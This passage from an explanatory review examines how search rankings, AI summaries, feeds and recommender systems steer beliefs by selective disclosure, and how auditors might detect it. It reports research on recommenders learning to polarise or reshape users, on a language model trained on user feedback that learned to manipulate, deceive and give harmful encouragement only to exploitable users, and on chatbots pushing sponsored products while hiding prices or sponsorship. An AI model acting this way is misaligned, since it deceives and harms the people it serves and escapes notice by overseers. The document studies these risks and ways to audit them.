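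The experiments measure how a biased ranking could affect people who are open to persuasion. Researchers dispute whether real search engines favour a candidate, and these experiments don't establish that they do. Most of the largest estimates come from Epstein's research group.

### The order of results or the mix

An independent experiment found no effect of ranking when the first page contained equal numbers of results for and against. Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, recruited people with mild opinions on one of five questions, such as whether obesity is a disease, and analysed the answers of 364 of them. Each person saw ten results. The most biased ranking put all five results for one side first, and the least biased mixed the two sides well.

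Reading the search results changed minds, with 70 percent of participants moving at least one point on a seven-point scale. But they moved about as far whichever ranking they saw. The data were roughly nine times as likely if ranking had no effect as if it had one.

However, this test measured how far people moved regardless of direction, so it could miss the effect of a biased ranking. Suppose half the readers of a well-mixed page move one point up and half move one point down, while every reader of a biased ranking moves one point toward the favoured side. The average distance is one point in both cases, so the test would show no difference.

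Looking for other explanations after the fact, Draws and colleagues found signs that people tended to adopt the majority view among the results they had examined. This could reconcile their findings with Epstein's. In Epstein's experiments, Kadoodle's 30 pages were enough to fill the first screen with one side, and participants clicked mainly on results there. Draws and colleagues' participants could see both sides on a single page, and clicked further down it than searchers usually do. If the mix of views in the results people read explains the difference, ranking steers people mainly by determining what they read, which makes it a form of selective disclosure. A search engine with thousands of pages on a topic could fill many screens with either side.

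### One-sided AI summaries

Search engines now often place an AI-written summary above the results, and many people may read it instead of opening any pages. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested the effect of making such a summary one-sided. In April 2025, they showed 2,004 American adults a page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page listed four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones, in random order. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary of these results, written by GPT-4o under instructions to cover only the benefits or only the harms.

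People who read a summary of benefits rated the product or practice 0.38 points higher on a six-point scale than people who saw no summary, and those who read a summary of harms rated it 0.40 points lower. Both differences are modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries of harms also made people less willing to consume the product and shifted their views on regulating it, while summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either.

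Everything in the summaries also appeared in the results below them, so a summary would not have changed the opinion of a reader who read the whole page and counted each fact once. Some participants presumably read only the summary, and others may have counted the same fact twice, like the policymakers in Weatherall and colleagues' simulation. In either case, a one-sided summary can influence people even if the evidence it omits is on the same screen.

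Xu and colleagues measured opinions immediately after a single viewing, and participants could not click on the results. Some of the material was false, so the experiment did not test selection among true facts alone. An earlier test of answer boxes, *The Answer Bot Effect*, found larger shifts, of up to 38.6 percent, but its boxes stated outright that one of two unfamiliar politicians was the better candidate.

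### Seven weeks on X

Feeds control more of what people see than search engines do, because they show items nobody asked for. In *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, Epstein and Flores (2024) found that a biased sequence of videos on an imitation of YouTube increased support for the favoured candidate by 51.5 to 65.6 percent among undecided voters. But this was another short simulation. *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) instead studied people using their own accounts on X.

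In the summer of 2023, X offered two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, reordered these posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts. Gauthier and colleagues, working independently of X, recruited active users in the United States, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

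Before the experiment, 76 percent of the participants used the algorithmic feed and 24 percent used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore test the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. The table shows the results for all four groups.

| | Stayed on chronological feed | Algorithm switched on | Stayed on algorithmic feed | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
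| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on made users' opinions more conservative. Users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They also became 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. These figures are imprecise, and the last could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 13 points. The evidence for an overall shift is stronger, because an index of all the questions about policy and current events moved by 0.12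 standard deviations, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. None of the three opinions changed by more than about one point, and no change was statistically significant. This part of the experiment had about three times as many participants, so it should have detected an equally large shift in the opposite direction. Switching the algorithm on or off did not affect which party people identified with or how much more warmly they felt toward their own party than toward the other. The experiment with Fox News viewers also changed views on current issues without changing political loyalties.

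#### What the algorithm showed

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6 percent of the chronological feed and 17.1 percent of the algorithmic one, while the share of liberal posts rose only from 32.0 to 33.0 percent. Politically, the feeds differed most in who was posting. News organisations accounted for 26.7 percent of posts in the chronological feed and 11.3 percent in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5 to 27.3 percent.

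The experiment therefore tests selection among posts rather than among true facts. An activist's post may contain an opinion, a falsehood, or a fact that news organisations left out, and any of these could have caused the shift in opinion.

The effects seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, but the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably. The results are also specific to X in 2023. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the effects may depend on the owner's preferences and that a platform can change its algorithm at any time, even during an experiment.

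#### Why switching it off changed so little

Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm introduces people to accounts they keep following after they turn it off. Participants whose algorithm was switched on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, particularly those of political activists. Those whose algorithm was switched off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

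The researchers also compared what participants would have seen in their chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points (about 60 percent) higher for people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm than for people who had never switched it on, though the true difference could be as small as 3 points or as large as 16. Returning to the chronological feed would therefore not have restored the mix of posts that people had before they used the algorithm.

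In the vaccine example, this would be like an advisor recommending several alarmist newspapers to the friend. If the friend subscribes, the alarming headlines keep coming after the advisor has left.

Switching on and switching off may also have had different effects because people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment react differently to the same posts. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control.

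### The null result on Facebook and Instagram

In an earlier and larger experiment during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this substantially changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation.

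This result is compatible with the one from X. The Meta experiment tested only the effect of switching an algorithm off, which had no detectable political effect on X either. Facebook's algorithm could have influenced users when they first encountered it, and they could have kept following the pages and groups it suggested. An experiment that starts after that and leaves those choices in place may find no effect.

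However, the two results could be compatible even if Facebook's algorithm had no such effect. The algorithm may never have favoured one side, and if so, switching it on would not have moved opinions in a common direction. Testing this would require people who have not yet used the algorithm, and they are hard to find on a platform where it has long been the default.

Experiments in which people leave a platform offer some support for Gauthier and colleagues' explanation, since leaving cuts people off from the accounts they follow as well as from the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. In another, during the 2020 election, deactivation reduced net support for Trump, but the effect fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving also cuts people off from everything else on the platform,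 so these effects may have had other causes.

### Two ways for a shift to last

A shift in opinion can outlast the algorithm that caused it if the person's set of sources has changed. The naive learner's way of updating would also preserve the shift, even if every later source were impartial. Suppose the vaccine is safe, and the naive friend spends a year with the advisor who favours "dangerous" before switching to an impartial one. Impartial headlines move the friend more slowly than the selected ones did, so undoing the year's effect takes nearly 17 months. Seven weeks after the switch, the friend is still almost certain that the vaccine is dangerous, and a survey would detect no change.

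Either process could explain why switching off an algorithm has no visible effect within a few weeks. The data from X directly support only the first. Participants changed which accounts they followed when they began using the algorithm, and long-term users did not reverse such changes when they turned it off. In the small group whose feeds the researchers could record at the end, the share of conservative posts also stayed about the same after users switched the algorithm off. People who still see the same mix of political views have little reason to change their minds.

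Nobody has tested the second process on a real feed. A test would have to switch off the algorithm and also undo the follows it led to. Opinions should then return fairly quickly to where they were if they depend mainly on current sources. If people instead accumulate evidence as the naive learner does, the return should take longer the more time they spent with the algorithm.

The existing data contain two hints that real opinions depend more on current sources. First, participants who had used X's algorithm for only seven weeks gave similar answers to those who had been using it all along. For example, 40.9 percent of the first group and 41.0 percent of the second expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment. If the effect kept accumulating, the long-term users' opinions should have shifted further. This comparison is weak because the two groups had initially chosen different feeds and may never have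 held the same opinions.

The second hint is that the Fox News viewers' opinions had largely reverted two months after the payments to watch CNN ended. But many of the viewers were still watching Fox, which may have pushed their opinions back, so this doesn't show what would happen with impartial sources.

Gauthier and colleagues did not survey their participants again after the seven weeks. They found that people who had switched the algorithm on were following different accounts by the end, but they don't know how long those people kept following those accounts or holding their new opinions.

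## Why might a recommender system select this way without being told to?

A recommender system may shift people's beliefs because doing so gets more clicks. According to *CTRL-Rec* (2025), modern recommender systems mainly optimise engagement, such as clicks, likes and replies. These metrics don't measure whether a user's beliefs are true or whether the system has changed them. If some beliefs lead to more clicks than others, a system that counts later sessions has an incentive to produce those beliefs.

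### Clicks today and clicks next month

Suppose that in each session a feed shows the friend either a football story or a vaccine headline. The friend clicks on half of the football stories. The chance that they click on a vaccine headline is 0.8 times the probability they assign to what it suggests, so it is 40 percent if they are undecided. They read the headline whether or not they click. Because they are a naive learner, each alarming headline multiplies their odds of "dangerous" by 1.5.

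A system rewarded only for the next click shows the undecided friend football, which they click on 50 percent of the time, rather than alarming headlines, which they click on 40 percent of the time at first. A system rewarded for all the clicks in 30 sessions does better with the alarming headlines. Their click rate rises to 48 percent in the second session, passes 50 percent in the third and then approaches 80, so they get about 22 clicks in total, compared with 15 for football. By the end, the friend is practically certain that the vaccine is dangerous, and has also become easier to predict. A guess that they will click on an alarming headline is now right about 80 percent of the time, whereas a guess about whether they would click on the football story was right only half the time.

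The system has no stake in vaccines. Reassuring headlines would have drawn just as many clicks by convincing the friend that the vaccine is safe.

A short-sighted system can also shift beliefs, but only by accident. If the friend is already more than 62.5 percent sure of the danger, an alarming headline is the best choice for getting the next click, and showing it strengthens the belief. The system would show the same headline even if doing so had no effect on the friend's belief.

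In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues noted that YouTube, Meta and other platforms seemed to be considering a switch to optimising long-term measures with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to earn a reward). One original aim was to reduce clickbait. Researchers are now building recommenders based on language models in a similar way. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with a language model that filters out overexposed kinds of content. *User Simulator-Guided Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Reasoning LLM-based Conversational Recommendation* (2026) trains a recommender through multi-turn conversations with a simulated user, whose feedback can be biased.

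### How retraining can restore the incentive

Rewarding a recommender system only for the next click may not prevent this kind of selection if the company keeps choosing between versions based on their longer-term results. Suppose a company runs 20 feeds that each consider only the next click. Every month, it compares their click rates over the whole month and replaces the worst feeds with copies of the best. One feed happens to overrate alarming vaccine headlines. Its click rate over 30 sessions is about 75 percent, compared with 50 percent for the feeds that show football, so the company copies it.

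A company may not know why one version of its recommender did better than another. *TourMart* (2026) describes the same problem with AI travel agents. Platforms test two versions of a message and count bookings, but a message that steers travellers toward a poorly matched trip with a high commission can produce as many bookings as one that finds them a better trip.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed the effect of such an outer loop in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the learning program does not respond to it, and "revealed" if the program would learn to respond. In one test, a program played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lost the program half a point immediately but gained it one point in the next round, so a program trained only on immediate reward should not have cooperated. Programs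 trained in the ordinary way almost never did, but programs often cooperated when an outer loop repeatedly replaced the worst fifth of them with copies of the best fifth, especially in large populations.

An outer loop is not always necessary. Q-learning, a standard method, was also set to consider only immediate reward, yet it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. Because it usually repeated its previous move, it tended to be cooperating when it received the reward for having cooperated before.

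Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender that tried to predict clicks. Showing a topic increased users' interest in it, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. The system could therefore improve its score by changing its users' interests or by losing users who were hard to predict. For example, if it predicts clicks with 80 percent accuracy for half of its users and 50 percent for the other half, its overall accuracy rises from 65 to 80 percent when the second half leaves, even though its predictions for the remaining users are no better.

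In 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, recommenders trained with the outer loop made accurate predictions sooner, but they also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. Typically, only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps. Among recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, those trained with the outer loop caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it. Krueger and colleagues designed the simulation to allow such changes, so the finding is that the outer loop made them larger or faster.

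They also tried moving the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This largely worked in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

### Polarise first, satisfy later

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a recommender on five simulated users, from "strong left" to "strong right". It made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point per click. The strong left user initially clicked on 40 percent of left-wing posts and 10 percent of the others. Each post from the opposing side made left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on posts from their own side later, up to a limit of 75 percent. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing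 views on social media can increase polarisation.

With left-wing users, the trained system went through three phases:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's leaning.
2. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing posts, although these earned few clicks.
3. In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing posts to a user who was now more likely to click on them.

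The system used the same strategy on right-wing users, with left and right swapped, and showed centrist posts to the centrist user, whom it could not polarise. It also used the strategy on types of user that did not appear in training.

This can increase total clicks. Showing the strong left user seven right-wing posts instead of left-wing ones loses about two clicks. If the user's click rate then reaches the limit, 15 left-wing posts get about 11 clicks instead of six.

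But a crude alternative earned similar rewards to the polarising strategy. It picked sources at random for ten recommendations and then stayed with the most successful one. Kasirzadeh and Evans found it worrying that training still kept producing the polarising strategy. The similar rewards may also be good news, since they suggest that a platform might give up this kind of steering without losing much.

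### Penalising shifts in preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed predicting how a recommender would change its users' preferences before anyone deploys it. The method trains a model on records of what users saw and chose, to infer how their preferences change. It then simulates the same users with a new recommender and compares the resulting preferences with "safe" ones that the designers consider unlikely to be a problem.

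The researchers used two such baselines: the preferences users started with, and those they would have developed with a random feed. During training, the recommender's score for each item is the sum of three quantities, which are the engagement expected from

- the user as they are now
- the same user with their original preferences
- the same user after a random feed instead.

The recommender therefore earns less from an item that appeals only to someone it has already changed. The table shows averages over 1,000 simulated ten-step sessions.

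| Engagement with the recommended items, judged by | Short-sighted system | Long-term system | Long-term system with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their preferences after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term system concentrated users' preferences in one region, where their choices were more predictable. The items it recommended had almost no value by users' original standards. The penalty prevented most of this, but it reduced current engagement by about 30 percent, which a company might not accept. The results were similar when the researchers trained the recommender on their estimated model of the users instead of on the simulated users.

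How well the penalty works depends on the baselines. In the football example, an alarming headline shown to a convinced friend scores 0.8 on current preferences and 0.4 on the original ones. If most vaccine headlines are reassuring, a random feed would have convinced the friend that the vaccine is safe, so the third score, on the random-feed baseline, is close to zero. The total of 1.2 is below football's 1.5, so the system no longer gains by steering. Without the random-feed baseline, the alarming headline would still score higher, by 1.2 to 1.0. If most of the available headlines were alarming, a random feed would also have frightened the friend, and the penalty would give no protection.

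The method also assumes that designers know how preferences turn into choices, though its predictions remained fairly accurate when the researchers' version of this was somewhat wrong. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-term system would manipulate its users, and that real people's preferences may change in more complicated ways, such as when their beliefs about the world change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a later proposal, replaces the penalty with limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences from a baseline, both in one step and in total.

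### From simulated users to real ones

These simulations show that ordinary training can produce steering, but not that it does so on real platforms. In each one, the researchers decided how recommendations would change users, and the system only had to learn that rule. A real system would have to detect a much weaker effect among everything else that changes people's minds. It might also gain more by improving its predictions than by changing its users.

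Evidence from real platforms is ambiguous. Carroll and colleagues point out that companies have had to demote angry posts and clickbait deliberately, as one would expect if their systems had learned to exploit such content. But such posts could also spread because people produce and share a lot of them. The experiment on X found that the algorithm shifted opinions, but it did not establish whether training had favoured the algorithm for doing so. Outsiders rarely get the access needed to find out, and a company has little reason to publicise an unwelcome answer.

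Experiments with language models are closer to real use, though they still rely on simulated people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn approval from simulated users. Some of these users were considering something harmful, such as trying a drug, and gave better ratings later in the conversation if they went ahead and enjoyed it. Without being told to, the chatbot learned to leave out the negative consequences, which made users much more likely to go ahead. The researchers acknowledge that it was unrealistic for all these users to have a good experience.

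In another experiment, only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and gave them that encouragement, while still giving the other 98 percent appropriate advice. Training can therefore find a harmful strategy that works on only a few people, and an average over all users could easily miss it. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another language model helped in some cases, but in others the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation.

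### When bad recommendations are good business

A seller can also gain by recommending a product to people it does not suit, even if buyers know about the practice. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) shows this with a model of two kinds of buyer. Suppose 70 of 100 buyers are "flexible" and value a product at €90. The other 30 are "picky", and half of them value it at €110 and half at €30. Picky buyers can't tell which half they are in before buying, but the seller can tell from its data. Each unit costs €75 to make, and everyone pays the same price.

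| Who gets a recommendation among picky buyers | Price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those it suits | €110 | 15 | €525 |
| Only those it suits | €90 | 85 | €1,275 |
| Those it suits and a third of the others | €90 | 90 | €1,350 |

Under the last policy, 20 picky buyers get a recommendation, and the product suits 15 of them. They know these odds, so they expect the product to be worth €90 on average and are willing to pay exactly that. As with the prosecutor and the judge, their beliefs are right on average, but five of them pay €90 for something worth €30 to them. Compared with honest recommendations at the same price, the seller gains €75 and picky buyers lose €300. The other €225 of their loss is wasted, because those five products cost more to make than they are worth to the people who buy them.

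The seller inflates its recommendations because it has to serve both groups at one price. If it could charge each group a different price, it would earn the most by recommending honestly, selling at €110 to the picky buyers the product suits and at €90 to the flexible ones. With these numbers, recommending honestly and charging €110 is also more profitable if more than two-thirds of buyers are picky. Peitz and Sobolev find that a rule requiring honest recommendations can backfire because a platform may respond in a way that drives flexible buyers to a less convenient sales channel.

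The bias can also go the other way. In a companion paper, *Biased recommendations and differentially informed consumers* (2025), some buyers know exactly what the product is worth to them and others don't. Depending on how these values are distributed, the seller may recommend too much, too little or the right amount. It recommends too little when the price it would set for informed buyers is so high that uninformed buyers will pay it only if a recommendation signals an especially good match.

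#### Shopping with a chatbot

Recent experiments have tested how language models behave when their instructions state a company's commercial interest. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to help users book flights and suggested that the models prioritise certain airlines. In more than half of their trials, 18 of the models recommended a sponsored flight over one that cost about half as much. Some also left out the price or didn't disclose that the flight was sponsored. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four such experiments on 12 models and found that a short added request from the user removed the preference for sponsored products, but did not solve the problem of harmful ones.

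People often follow such recommendations. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. When a search engine ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent of participants chose one, about the rate expected by chance. A chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally raised this only to 26.8 percent. When the chatbot was instructed to persuade, 61.2 percent chose a sponsored book, and fewer than a quarter of those participants reported noticing any bias. The order of the books mattered much less than what the chatbot said about them.

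A system can also steer people by choosing what to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) describes a simulation in which one AI model asked a simulated shopper a question, and a second model used the answer to recommend one of two products without knowing which was sponsored. Suppose the sponsored headphones are more comfortable, their rival has a longer battery life, and both sound equally good. Asking whether comfort matters more than sound will favour the sponsored pair, even if the shopper cares most about battery life and answers truthfully. Telling the first model to ask such one-sided questions raised the share of sponsored choices from 40 to 70 percent. The share didn't change when the instructions only mentioned that the platform would benefit from a sale and told the model to stay helpful.

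In all these experiments, the commercial motive came from instructions. The experiments show how a chatbot can act on such a motive, but not whether training for sales would produce the same behaviour without such instructions.

### Is it manipulation if nobody intended it?

Whether unintended steering counts as manipulation depends on the definition. Carroll and colleagues (2023) identify four criteria that definitions tend to use.

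A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. It won't necessarily act on that incentive, and it may influence people even without one.

**Intent.** Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves its objective. They do not mean that the system has a mind, and they hold its designers responsible either way. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest testing whether training would have produced different recommendations if recommendations had no effect on the user's preferences. The long-term feed in the football example meets this test, because it would have shown football in that case. The short-sighted feed that shows an alarming headline to an already worried friend does not meet it. The version that the company copied is harder to classify, because it never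 planned anything, yet the company kept it for its effect on users.

Carroll and colleagues think influence probably has to be covert to count as manipulation. Someone who knows about the influence and accepts it has been persuaded, not manipulated. But it is unclear how much a person must know for this to apply. The buyers in Peitz and Sobolev's model know the seller's policy exactly, while users of a real feed may know only that an algorithm chose the posts.

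Under one definition, an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. To apply this to a feed, one has to decide what users would have seen otherwise, which is the same difficulty as choosing a baseline for the penalty.

Some researchers avoid the problem of defining harm by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this definition would include a program that picks maths exercises to help students learn. A definition that leaves out intent can also be too broad, because it would count a system as manipulative if it misled someone once while trying random actions.

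In financial markets, manipulation must be intentional to be illegal in the United States, but not in the United Kingdom. Most American laws against deceptive trading don't require intent, but courts still treat it as important evidence, and they have little precedent for establishing what an algorithm intended.

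## How could an outsider detect that a source is selecting?

An outsider can detect selective disclosure by comparing what a source showed with what it could have shown. Every item is true, so no single item reveals the selection, and a single page of results rarely does. In *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, Haak and Schaer (2022) make this point about the search terms Google suggests as people type. Users and search companies usually notice an offensive suggestion, but a bias toward certain topics becomes visible only in a much larger collection of suggestions. An auditor therefore has to count items and know what count to expect from an impartial source.

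### How many headlines a test needs

Suppose an auditor knows that the vaccine is safe and that each headline has a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial advisor would show alarming headlines 40 percent of the time, and the advisor who favours "dangerous" would show them 64 percent of the time. The auditor collects 50 headlines and accuses the advisor of selecting if at least 27 are alarming. The auditor would then wrongly accuse an impartial advisor 3 percent of the time and miss the selective one 5 percent of the time. With 100 headlines and a cut-off of 53, both error rates are below 1 percent.

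Occasional selection is much harder to detect. If an advisor selects on one day in ten, 42.4 percent of the headlines they show are alarming. To keep both error rates at 5 percent, the auditor would need about 4,500 headlines, which takes more than 12 years at one a day.

The test also assumes that an impartial advisor would show 40 percent alarming headlines, which is true only if the vaccine is safe. If the vaccine is dangerous, an impartial advisor would show 60 percent, and distinguishing that from the selecting advisor's 64 percent takes about 1,600 headlines. If the advisor who favours "dangerous" selects on only five days in six, the share for a safe vaccine is also exactly 60 percent, and no number of headlines can distinguish this advisor from an impartial one reporting on a dangerous vaccine.

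An auditor who can also see the headlines that the advisor left out needs far less data. The auditor looks only at mornings with one headline of each kind, because the advisor has no real choice on the others. An impartial advisor tosses a coin on these mornings, and has a 1 in 128 chance of showing the alarming headline on all of the first seven, which take about 15 days to come up. An advisor who favours "dangerous" shows the alarming headline every time. The auditor doesn't need to know whether the vaccine is safe, because an impartial advisor tosses a coin either way.

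Turner and colleagues could check medical journals for selection by comparing them with the FDA's files, but nobody keeps such files for a social feed.

### Comparing one feed with another

Several researchers have proposed that an auditor who cannot see what was withheld could compare two feeds instead. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2021) proposes comparing the feeds of two similar users. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) compares a user's real feed with a baseline feed, which is what the same user would see under an agreed neutral rule. It covers a feed at a single moment, and *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (Huleihel and Refael, 2024) does the same for feeds that change over time.

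In each audit, the null hypothesis is what the auditor assumes unless the data contradict it. "Black-box access" means the auditor can run the platform's algorithm on chosen inputs and see the resulting feeds, but not the code.

| Audit | Null hypothesis | Data needed | Guarantee | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and Shah | The same probabilities generate both users' feeds | Black-box access and pairs of comparable user profiles, which can be invented | For long feeds, the chance of a false alarm is at most a chosen ε per pair | Items in a feed are independent draws from one distribution of a known type |
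| Cen and colleagues | The same probabilities generate the real and baseline feeds | Black-box access to the real algorithm and a baseline algorithm | For long feeds, the chance of a false alarm is at most a chosen α per profile | As above, and the platform provides a suitable baseline |
| Huleihel and Refael | The average gap between real and reference (baseline) feeds is within a tolerance | Both feeds for every user over the whole period | With enough data, the verdict is correct with a chosen probability, unless the gap falls between two limits | Each item depends only on the one before, and the pattern stays fixed during the test |

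#### Two similar users

One rule that Cen and Shah consider is that medical advice about COVID-19 should not depend on a user's politics. The auditor invents a left-leaning and a right-leaning profile, obtains a feed of *m* items for each, and estimates the parameters θ and θ′ that describe how the algorithm picked the items. The platform fails if

(θ̂ − θ̂′)ᵀ I(θ̂) (θ̂ − θ̂′) ≥ (2 ÷ *m*) × χ²(1 − ε),

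where the hats mark estimates. I is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely a feed reveals its parameters, and χ²(1 − ε) is a cut-off from standard statistical tables.

If the only parameter is the share *p* of alarming headlines, and ε is 5 percent, this becomes

(p̂ − p̂′)² ÷ [p̂(1 − p̂)] ≥ 7.68 ÷ *m*.

If one profile gets 64 percent alarming headlines and the other gets 40 percent, the left side of the inequality is 0.25. The right side is 0.31 for feeds of 25 headlines and 0.15 for feeds of 50, so the platform passes with the shorter feeds and fails with the longer ones. A pass may therefore mean only that the auditor had too little data.

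Cen and Shah want to ensure that nobody could tell from users' decisions which of the two feeds they had seen, but their auditor never observes those decisions. The formula instead uses the estimates of a hypothetical "most gullible user", who takes every item at face value and learns as much from it as the data allow. If the two feeds would leave even this user with indistinguishable beliefs, they should have no more effect on someone stubborn or sceptical. The most gullible user closely resembles the naive learner.

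The audit can catch a source that steers people in different directions, such as a sycophantic chatbot. It would not catch the advisor who favours "dangerous", because that advisor shows every listener the same mix of headlines, 64 percent of them alarming.

A platform can also pass by making its feeds more varied, which lowers the Fisher information. Cen and Shah consider this an advantage because left-leaning and right-leaning users would both see more from the other side. But in their simplest example, the platform adds variety without changing the average of either feed, so the two groups' feeds could still differ in average slant.

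#### The real feed and the baseline

Cen and colleagues can catch the advisor who favours "dangerous" if the baseline is a coin toss between the same two headlines. Their default baseline also draws at random, but from content the user has agreed to see, such as posts by friends and pages they follow. On Twitter, the baseline could be the chronological timeline.

The auditor shuffles the real and baseline feeds to avoid knowing which is which, and applies nearly the same formula as before. Testing many profiles increases the chance of a false alarm, so the auditor sets a stricter false-alarm limit for each. With 100 profiles and a limit of 0.05 percent each, the chance of any false alarm is at most about 5 percent.

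Cen and colleagues designed the audit to fit American law, which shields platforms from liability for what users post and makes it hard for the government to define acceptable content. Their auditor checks only whether the platform has moved a user away from what that user chose. A feed full of conspiracy theories will therefore pass if the user follows sources of conspiracy theories. Cen and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and recommend combining the audit with other rules.

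#### Feeds over time

Huleihel and Refael object that a platform could pass the earlier audits by behaving well only while someone is testing it. They also think the most gullible user may be far more gullible than any real person, which would cause too many false alarms. Their auditor instead follows many users over a longer period.

For each user, the auditor estimates how likely each kind of item is to come right after any given kind, such as one alarming story after another, in both the real feed and the reference feed. The auditor then takes the largest gap between the two feeds' estimates and averages these gaps over all users. The platform should pass if the average is below a lower limit and fail if it is above an upper one. Between the limits, the method guarantees neither result. Both feeds must show every kind of item often enough for reliable estimates, so rare kinds of content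 make the audit slow.

An average across all users can hide that a small group is being steered. If a platform shifts the feeds of 2 percent of its users by 48 percentage points and leaves the rest alone, the average gap is less than one point. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained similarly gave harmful encouragement only to the 2 percent of users who rewarded it. Huleihel and Refael note that their method can test the most affected user instead of the average, although this brings back some of the problems they wanted to avoid.

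They acknowledge that an auditor may find it hard to obtain both feeds. An outsider could hardly do so without the platform's help.

### Who chooses the baseline?

The result of a baseline audit depends on what the auditor compares the feed with. Suppose 40 percent of all published headlines about the vaccine are alarming, but 60 percent are in the newspapers the friend follows. A feed with 60 percent alarming headlines passes when compared with those newspapers, because it matches the friend's own choices, but fails when compared with everything published. Both results are correct, but only the second indicates whether the friend is getting a fair sample of the evidence.

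In Cen and colleagues' audit, the platform provides the baseline algorithm, so it has an interest in choosing a lenient one. Huleihel and Refael have experts choose the baseline, guided by what users have agreed to. One option they suggest is the feed a platform would choose if it cared only about the user's benefit, but someone would then have to define that benefit.

An algorithm can also change a baseline built from a user's own choices. In the experiment on X, seven weeks with the algorithm changed whom people followed, and therefore what their chronological feeds contained. An auditor who then compared the algorithmic feed with the chronological one would miss this part of the effect. A baseline built from the accounts people followed before they switched the algorithm on would avoid this problem, but it would become outdated as their interests changed.

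#### Relevance or slant?

A feed can differ from a random sample because it selects what is useful to its reader. Someone with severe allergies may want every report of an allergic reaction to a vaccine, and a feed that provides those reports would fail a test that compares it with random selection.

The auditor can reduce this problem by comparing items that are equally relevant but point in opposite directions, like the two headlines on a mixed morning. This works less well if the platform measures relevance by clicks. If alarming headlines get more clicks, they count as more relevant, so the auditor needs another measure, such as ratings by people who don't know which items the platform showed.

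The auditor also has to decide which features of the items to record. If the auditor records only whether each headline is alarming or reassuring, a feed with the right proportion of each will pass the audit even if it always picks the most frightening of the alarming headlines and the dullest of the reassuring ones. Recording more features reduces this risk but requires more data.

### Test accounts and automated queries

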